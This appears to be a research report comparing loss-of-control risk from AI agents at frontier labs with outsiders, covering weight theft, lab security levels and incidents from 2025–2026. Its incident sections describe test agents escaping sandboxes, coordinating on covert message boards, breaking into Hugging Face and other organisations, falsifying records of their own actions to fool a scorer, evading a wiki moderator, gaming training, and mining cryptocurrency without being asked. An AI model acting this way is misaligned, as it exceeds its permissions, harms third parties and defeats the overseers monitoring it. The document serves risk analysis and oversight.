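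Scaffolds have a similar problem. OpenClaw has no central off switch, according to Claw Times, so a security fix protects only the owners who install it. A model provider can still cut off an OpenClaw agent that rents its model, but the agent might continue on a different model if the scaffold can switch.

### Telling other people

Once the operator has found the rented machine, telling the cloud company can help find any others. Telling the model's developer does little for d in the current incident, but it might prevent the same fault elsewhere, and it could lower u and raise d for everyone who uses the model later.

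Even the labs have incomplete rules for reporting problems. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds their own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI had none. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments where that would help safety, and Z.ai reported a policy of notifying a regulator. A small firm has a reason not to report an incident, since its customers might leave. A hobbyist probably doesn't know whom to tell, and may not realise that the agent's behaviour was more than a bug.

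### How the steps combine

The percentages below are invented, like those in the worked example. They include the same 5% for the labs and 50% for everyone else, represented here by the small firm, plus a figure for a less careful hobbyist.

| | Frontier lab | Small firm | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier blocks the fault (b) | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Someone notices in time (n) | 95% | 50% | 20% |
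| The response stops all of it (s) | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Nothing stops it in time (1 − d) | 5% | 50% | 86% |

A better response does little for people who rarely notice faults. Even if they could stop every fault they noticed, 40% would still get through at the small firm and 76% with the hobbyist. The hobbyist would gain more by matching the lab's isolation of the agent, which would cut the figure from 86% to 45%, because a sandbox works even when nobody is watching.

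If every outsider were as careless as this hobbyist, the labs' advantage on 1 − d would rise from a factor of 10 to about 17. The overall break-even ratio would rise from 3,000 to about 5,100, adding less than a month to the break-even lag on the gentle curve. The worst possible outsider, who never stops anything, would be only slightly worse. The labs' 1 − d can change by a much larger factor, so the 95% assumed for them matters more than the exact figure for outsiders.

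### Comparing the companies

No one has measured these probabilities, but there are several comparisons of what companies disclose. This table combines the Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026 with METR's list of published safety policies from December 2025.

| Company | Overall grade | Public plan for monitoring its own use of AI | Published safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
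| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Only where it judges the risk unacceptable | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Regular risk assessments | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | None found | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | None found | No |
| xAI | F | None found | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | None found | No |
| Mistral | F | None found | No |

The four companies without a published policy all release open-weight models, and none scored above D−. That fits the view that safety practice is worse behind the frontier. But xAI also failed, so a company can build highly capable models without good safety practice. The best overall grade in the index was C+. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. These low grades are another reason to doubt that labs stop 95% of their faults.

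Part of the gap may come from differences in disclosure. The institute relied mainly on public information, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey. Z.ai did, and reported that it logs and analyses all of its internal use, though this does not appear in any public plan. Staufer and colleagues had the same difficulty with their index of agents, where they found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. They found information on all eight safety topics for Anthropic's Claude Code, but on only one for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI.

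Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment by their own organisation, the Centre for Future Generations, that found similarly large differences between developers, with some having robust procedures and others no structured safety framework. Without a common standard, one company can publish a model with little testing even if another would consider it too dangerous to release.

These comparisons all cover fairly large companies. Nobody grades ten-person firms or hobbyists, so most of the evidence for the largest gap in the invented figures comes from the OpenClaw scans.

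### Changing the practice but not the model

Companies differ in their models as well as their practice, so comparing them cannot show how much practice alone matters. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same and changed how agents divided up the work. It repeated each test with five Claude models.

In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

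The teams' choices were much less safe than those of single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower. The test included 28 patients with sepsis, so about 16 or 17 more were sent home untreated. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than about five points for the other two models.

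Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. The teams tested the finished program less often, were less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and were less likely to try to fix this when they did. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

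The researchers then tried various ways to make the teams safer. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team.

| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 |

The safety lead was one of the coding agents, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any part of it. Making each coding agent responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The safety lead also worked unevenly on two of the five models, and only combining it with a written specification reliably closed the gap.

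Teams trailed single agents by less on a second task, building a news recommender that could either avoid misinformation or attract more views. Mythos Preview's teams did only three points worse than its single agents, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. Combining a safety lead with a specification was again the most reliable fix, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. In a third set of tests, which involved writing consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single-agent score.

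So practice alone can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and a developer cannot tell from testing one agent how a team of the same agents will behave. But these results don't give a value for d, because no agent was trying to escape, every safety lead was an AI, and a low score partly reflects a choice to save money. They also favour the labs less clearly than one might expect, because a hobbyist who runs one agent avoids the problem of unpredictable teams, while a lab with large teams of agents has to organise them well.

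The earlier studies of monitors are more directly relevant to d. Their catch rates range from about 30% to about 90%. If better visibility explains that whole range, it cuts the share of missed faults from about 70% to about 10%, a sevenfold reduction, which is close to the invented tenfold gap between labs and outsiders.

### How far a hobbyist's agent can reach

A hobbyist's mistakes may still matter less, because their agent starts with one or two machines, little money and no access to the training of the next generation of models. An agent inside a lab may be able to reach more machines and money, as well as that training. Asked about internal use, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could plausibly succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. Anthropic's safety policy acknowledges that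 AI systems will do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, so a deceptive model might corrupt the evidence about itself.

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email that suggests how few resources an independent agent might have. The sender claimed to be a Claude agent with one rented server, a digital wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to increase that to $10. It also claimed that no identity check had blocked it in 20 hours. This is only one case, and nothing in the email proves that an AI wrote it without help.

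In the formula, limited reach mostly lowers k. If starting with fewer resources makes an outsider's unstopped runs ten times less likely to become unrecoverable, weaker capability has to provide only a 300-fold reduction instead of a 3,000-fold one. The break-even lag on the gentle curve then falls from about 14 months to 10. This helps the hobbyists' case substantially, although the factor of ten is a guess.

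The advantage is smaller for some hobbyists than for others. At least 30% of the exposed OpenClaw copies in Censys' January scan appeared to run on Alibaba's cloud, where an agent with the right password could rent more machines. The chief executive's assistant presumably had access to much more than a home computer. Email access and saved passwords can also connect a personal agent to an employer's systems, so its reach depends more on its owner's accounts than on the machine it runs on.

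A fault may also be harder to notice when the agent's reach is small. An agent that damages a lab's training run interrupts the work of people whose job is to find out why. One that uses a little spare capacity on a forgotten server may cause so little disruption that nobody investigates. It does less harm each week, but it has longer to find another password.

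## Stolen weights: frontier capability without the frontier lab's safeguards

Outside the frontier labs, developers with careless safety practices usually have weaker models, but theft can give them a frontier model. A thief has no capability lag on the day they copy a lab's weights, and falls behind only as newer models appear. A thief who took an unreleased model would be ahead of the lab's paying customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that the labs' most capable and potentially dangerous models probably run only inside the companies.

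In the worked example, an outsider's deployment was 30 times as likely as a lab's to produce an unstopped run. A thief's deployment with no lag is therefore 30 times as risky as a lab's. It stays riskier than the lab's until the lag reaches almost six months on the gentle curve or about six weeks on the steep one.

But the thief's deployment becomes safer only relative to the labs' newest models. The stolen model doesn't get weaker as others overtake it, and fine-tuning or a better scaffold could make it stronger. If it could escape permanently on the day of the theft, it can still do so a year later, unless the world's defences have improved.

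### What comes with the weights and what does not

Many of a lab's safeguards are separate programs that run outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited hacking work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, notes that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights but different filters. Fable is the version with safeguards against hacking, so anyone who stole its weights would in effect have Mythos.

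The lab can't monitor a stolen copy of its model, and the thief doesn't have the lab's incident team or the staff who know the model's faults. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They recognised this as a sign that the model was gaming its training, and undid three days of that training. A thief who saw similar notes might not realise that anything was wrong.

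*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, explains that algorithmic insights are harder to steal than weights because they are spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. A brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on, but a thief who takes only the weights may be able to run a frontier model without being able to diagnose it or build its successor.

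The model's trained behaviour does come with the weights. If the thief changes nothing, u stays at the lab's 1% instead of rising to 3%, and a stolen deployment is 10 times as risky as a lab's rather than 30 times. But thieves have good reasons to retrain the model. They may want help with crimes it refuses to assist with, and a model with strong ethical objections might even work against them.

The risk also depends on which model the thieves take. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds that labs keep for internal use. "Helpful-only" models have no built-in safeguards, and staff use them for safety tests and research. "Model organisms" are models that researchers have trained to misbehave, for example by cheating or by pretending to share their trainers' aims. A thief who copied a model organism by mistake would have a frontier model with a much higher u than the public version,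 and might not find out until it misbehaved.

### Why thieves hide faults

A lab that finds its agent on somebody else's machines can call the owner, the cloud company and the police. A thief who lost control of a stolen model could not do this without revealing the theft and where the weights are. Anthropic (2026) classes the unauthorised copying of a powerful model's weights as a critical safety incident in its proposed framework for AI law. A lab could comply with rules about such incidents, but after a theft only the thief can see what the stolen model is doing.

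The thief's precautions could also protect a runaway agent. If the thief rents machines under false names and makes payments that are hard to trace, an agent that spread from those machines would also be difficult to find. Outsiders would take longer to notice it and would have nobody to ask for a list of its passwords.

One advantage of secrecy is that it gives the thief a reason to supervise the model closely or keep it off the internet, since an agent that attracts attention could expose the theft. A state that wanted the model for weapons research could run it on an isolated network, but a criminal group that wanted it for breaking into other people's computers could not.

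### States, criminals and public leaks

How much risk a theft adds depends heavily on who ends up with the weights.

| | State | Criminal group | Public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Its own data centres | Rented or stolen machines | Ranges from a laptop to a data centre |
| Skill with AI | High | Probably moderate | Ranges from none to expert |
| Number of users | Limited, and under orders | Few | Anyone with enough hardware |
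| Motive to keep control | Strong, to protect the secret and itself | Strong while the model earns money | Mixed; some people might release an agent on purpose |

The next table puts invented figures on these differences.

| | Frontier labs | State | Criminal group | Public leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance of an unauthorised course per year (u) | 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 3% |
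| Chance that nothing stops it in time (1 − d) | 5% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Unstopped runs per year | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 150 |

On the day of the theft, k is the same for everyone, so the state and the criminal group each pose three times the labs' risk, and the public leak poses 300 times. On the gentle curve, the risk from the state or the criminals falls to the labs' level at a lag of about two months, and the risk from the public leak does so at about ten months.

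The figure for a public leak depends on how many people could run the model. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with five trillion weights would need 2.5 terabytes of memory, which exceeds the combined capacity of two servers with eight 141-gigabyte chips each. That rules out nearly all hobbyists, but not companies or well-funded criminals. In an earlier study on protecting weights, RAND (2024) put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, an agent that used 100 million tokens a day would cost under $500 a day.

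The need for large machines also gives the authorities some leverage. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so legal takedown requests work better against them than against small models. Such requests would be much less effective against a state with its own data centres.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that labs should protect weights against criminals partly because criminals might publish what they steal. The number of users could then go from a few dozen to thousands overnight, and nobody could reverse the release.

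A state might instead use the model to speed up its own AI research. In that case N could be much larger than 1,000, and an agent that went wrong would have access to data centres and to the training of the next model. Such a theft could also make the labs less careful. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the public-information version of *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, so a theft that erased the lead would leave the leader with none. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the thief would still lack the lab's know-how and perhaps its computing power.

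### Who could steal what

The usual scale for how well a lab protects its weights comes from a 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, identified 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest class of attacker that level would probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it would probably stop |
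|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3, for example, lets authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system. These limits help because the files are so large. At one gigabit a second, two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send, but at one megabyte a second they take 23 days, which gives the lab far longer to notice the theft. Some of the experts thought such limits very useful and cheap, while others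 thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to normal work.

"Probably stop" refers to a single operation. RAND says its SL4 attackers can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. If just ten of those targeted one lab, and each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40% a year.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the frontier labs' security as broadly equivalent to SL3 as of mid-2026. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart gave a slightly lower personal estimate, with most labs finishing SL2 and moving to SL3 and a few starting on SL4. Thiergart added that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops. Neither source rates the labs individually. Together, they suggest that a capable state could probably steal frontier weights if it made this a priority, and that a strong criminal group might be able to steal them from a weaker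 lab.

Anthropic has published the most detail about its weight security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers" who try to steal weights, but says it cannot assure any particular level of protection against future attackers. It has adopted some measures that come close to SL4, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that only approved programs may run. It has also reduced how many staff and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

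The higher levels are still some way off. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, partly because it requires keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolation soon. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls meant to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, reports that Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

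The insider who copies the weights could also be the lab's own model. Anthropic now says its security must also cover the risk that its models hack their way out of its systems. If a model succeeded, that would be a more direct route to loss of control than ordinary theft, because there would be no thief with an interest in controlling it.

### Leaks so far

In the best-known leak, which did not involve a break-in, someone posted a link to the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on the web forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta had offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence about a week earlier, in February 2023, and could not recall the leaked copies. LLaMA was a strong model for its time, but OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

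In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models, which approached GPT-4's performance, had also leaked. RAND counts LLaMA as a known case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and Mistral's model as arguably a second. Neither leak led to a loss of control, but both happened before agents could work independently for hours, so they are weak evidence of what a leak would lead to today.

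As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier lab's closed weights. This is weaker evidence of good security than it sounds, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, and the lab may not notice. RAND reports that most intrusions by state-level attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

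### Stolen access

Stealing access to a model is much easier than stealing its weights. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company began a limited release. They could use a frontier model with no lag behind authorised users, but the model stayed on machines that Anthropic could control.

The provider can therefore end the theft once it finds out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained one case of unauthorised access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took any weights.

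Detection can take much longer. GajShield, a security company, describes how attackers in March 2026 found an agent dashboard that a METR researcher had put online. A bug had silently disabled the dashboard's login check. The attackers asked the agent for the key to METR's account with a model provider, and the agent gave it to them. They used the key for about three weeks, consuming roughly $600,000 worth of computing. METR didn't notice because its tests normally use enormous numbers of tokens and the provider had supplied the credits free, with no natural spending limit.

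A runaway agent could use a stolen key in the same way. In AISI's long cyber tests, 100 million tokens of Claude cost about $85. At that price, the METR key could have supported more than 300 agents, each using 100 million tokens a day, for the whole three weeks. When METR cancelled the key, all of them would have been left without a model unless they had already found another key or switched to an open-weight model. The key gave access only to public models, so the attackers could not have used METR's more sensitive access to unreleased ones.

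### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model on them. The strong model's provider can close the developer's accounts, but it cannot take back the answers or switch off the new model.

The new model has none of the provider's filters or monitoring, and it learns only from what the answers show. A developer who keeps solved problems and working code but discards the refusals will copy a good deal of the ability and much less of the restraint. Some good behaviour may still carry over, since a careful model's answers include examples of careful work.

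Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how it reached a solution. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI shortens long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival.

Distillation takes time, however, and the copy is usually less capable than the original. A developer that distills a frontier model therefore becomes a fast follower, perhaps months behind the lab, whereas one that steals the weights matches the lab's capability. With a three-month lag, a careless follower would still be riskier than the lab on the gentle curve, but far safer on the steep one.

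## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

The most serious control incidents that companies have disclosed began inside frontier labs, mostly while the labs were testing how well their models could hack. For those tests, the labs had switched off some of the safeguards that protect their public products.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have had no solution.

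OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox with no internet access and no permitted way to contact other agents. But the agents could install software through an internal service that the sandboxes shared. They discovered they could leave messages for one another there, then found flaws in the service that let them reach the internet.

The first message dates from 12 May, during an earlier training run, and OpenAI missed several chances to stop what followed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, but the managers who later handled the incident did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI's security team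 blocked a flaw it knew about and had rebuilt the service by 8 July, which wiped the messages, but the agents had a new message board the same day.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

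The attack achieved nothing for the agents, because they had already worked out how to produce the flags. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the flags, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to Axios, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used exposed passwords to get into four accounts on four other services.

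Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, less than a week after the agents first obtained working passwords. Its security team had already detected and stopped the activity, partly with open-weight models. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in a day later. In the meantime, the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

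In the formula for 1 − d, noticing a fault (n) and stopping all of it (s) are separate steps. Some of OpenAI's staff noticed this fault in May, but nobody stopped it until July. The case is also a real example of faults occurring together. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers and expected the research to be useful.

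Training was part of the cause. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts during one training run, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI had therefore raised u by accident while making a model that rarely gave up.

The agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. These changes were small, and in their reasoning the agents mentioned only the scoring program, never human readers. But the same method would work against any monitor that relies on that record.

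The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it described pausing a pre-release model in a separate case, after the model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been using public websites as message boards. The programmer Simon Willison gives a timeline for DseWiki, a dormant wiki for German-speaking programmers. Agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and removed them. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

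The edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but resumed briefly at the start of July. One of the backup pages was named after US construction wages, so the agents may have had an ordinary data-gathering task, though their activity went far beyond that.

The public learned of this in September. Reuters reports that a group including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters published it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that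 outside researchers had found 12 more websites the agents had reached.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* puts the total at 15,000 to 18,000 edits and says the wiki was unavailable at the time of publication. The damage was small compared with the Hugging Face break-in, and the agents needed less skill because the wiki accepts edits from the public. A much weaker model could have done most of this, but only if its owner was running large numbers of agents and not watching what they posted.

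### Anthropic searches its own records

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic mentioned the model's willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Claude models first broke into real companies' systems that month, but Anthropic did not find out until July.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs, starting two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs searched, in three separate incidents, had reached the real systems of three organisations. In each of the six, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connected.

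The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. In four runs it took passwords and keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early on, Claude had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
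- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the target was real, it stopped.

Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at that point had not noticed anything.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that everything around them was simulated. That is reasonable for most of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7. The newest model behaved best. Anthropic treats this as a hopeful sign but not a firm result, since the three models were in different situations.

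Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, and none of the attacks used an unknown flaw. Open-weight models a few months behind could probably have done the same. An open connection that nobody had checked made the incidents possible.

Anthropic later widened its search. It found four incidents, including the one with Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic has since added an automatic check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run, and alerts a person.

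In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic calls most of this persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

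The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. On 18 July, Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case, and nothing stopped Claude from submitting it. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, so it never reached the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police heard about it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic notified them.

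### Cases outside the frontier labs

ROME is an agent with 30 billion weights, built by a team affiliated with Alibaba. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (December 2025), describes an incident that occurred while the agent was training on tasks that involved running code. The cloud provider's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside hacker.

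But the alerts kept coming back, and the team eventually matched them to moments when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the training hardware to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either.

The team found the cause because it had a firewall, detailed training logs and a reason to compare them. A hobbyist with the same agent might have noticed only a higher electricity bill. If the alerts had not recurred, the team might have blamed a hacker and closed the case, and no one would have counted the incident as caused by AI.

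In another case, a user's OpenClaw agent hacked a gym's booking system while running on Claude. The user was renting a frontier model, so weaker capability offered no protection. The stakes at a gym are low, but the same model and scaffold could gain access to more important systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which is neither a frontier lab nor a careless deployer, contained its own July incident within about an hour of discovering it. An organisation testing a capable model can therefore respond without weeks of delay, at least once somebody has noticed the problem.

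### The cases side by side

| Case and deployer | Model | Task | What failed | Who noticed | How long it took | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | Internal research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking test | Isolation from the internet and other agents | Some OpenAI staff, then Hugging Face | 68 days from first message to full investigation | Code run on 41 servers, four private repositories copied |
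| German wiki (OpenAI) | Unnamed OpenAI agents | Possibly data gathering | Limits on agents' activity online | A moderator, then outside researchers | About four weeks until most edits stopped | At least 15,000 edits |
| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, internal research model | Hacking test | Internet left connected by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review | Up to about three months | Passwords and keys taken, a database with several hundred rows of real data reached, malicious code run on 15 systems |
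| False police tip (Anthropic) | Haiku 4.5 | Example tasks on random web pages | No block on sending a real form | Anthropic | 81 days until the police knew | One tip, marked as spam |
| Cryptocurrency mining (Alibaba-affiliated team) | ROME | Training tasks that involved running code | Limits on outgoing connections | The cloud provider's firewall | Several training runs | Computing power diverted |

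Capability seems to have affected how serious an incident became more than whether one happened. Haiku 4.5 and ROME were far weaker than OpenAI's research model, but both still did things nobody wanted. Only OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and spread through another company's servers. There were also far more of them, and they could share what they learned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

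The implications for safety practice are harder to judge, because practice varies so much within a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic removed some safeguards from their hacking tests to measure the most the models could do, so they were running some of their most capable models with some of their weakest protections. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

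In the earlier comparison of single deployments, a careless follower one month behind the frontier scored 17 on the gentle curve, against 1 for a careful lab. An equally careless team inside the careful lab would score 30, because it would have no lag. Judging by these incidents, the most dangerous deployment may be an internal test at a company whose products are well protected.

The cases also suggest that the worked example's figure of 1,000 deployments for the labs may be too low. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym experiments alone launched tens of thousands of agents. These were short runs, but if 30,000 agents ran for five days each, they would total about 410 years of agent time. A lab that ran many such experiments could easily reach ten times the assumed figure, which would cut the break-even ratio from 3,000 to 300.

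We cannot estimate what share of faults the labs stop in time from the same cases. The list includes only faults that nothing stopped in time, and nobody publishes a list of the agents that a sandbox blocked.

### METR's finding on rogue deployments

Some months before the break-in, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether something like it could happen. It assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used them.

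METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without people knowing.

OpenAI's agents came close to this description within a few months. People had started all of them and knew they were running, but the people in charge of the security response did not know that hundreds of agents had drifted from their separate tests and were working together. The agents had also divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

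"Minimal" matters here because a small rogue deployment may not last. Each of OpenAI's agents existed only as long as its test run. By the morning of 12 July many of the runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the attack lost momentum. It probably also slowed because these agents had found little about the scoring program.

METR's assessment covered only four large companies, so it cannot show whether labs are more exposed to rogue deployments than outsiders are. It does suggest that an agent needs less skill to start one inside a lab, because the computing power, the network and other agents are already there.

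### What incident counts can show

The Guardian reported a sharp rise in AI incidents in August 2026. A rising count can mean that agents misbehave more often, that more agents are running, or that more people are looking for incidents. The count also does not show who ran the agents.

In 2026, the timing of disclosures clearly depended on when people looked for incidents. Anthropic's break-ins went back to April, but Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's announcement. The wiki edits went back to May, and Von Arx's group found them by searching. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a surge from July to October, even though much of the activity took place in the spring and early summer.

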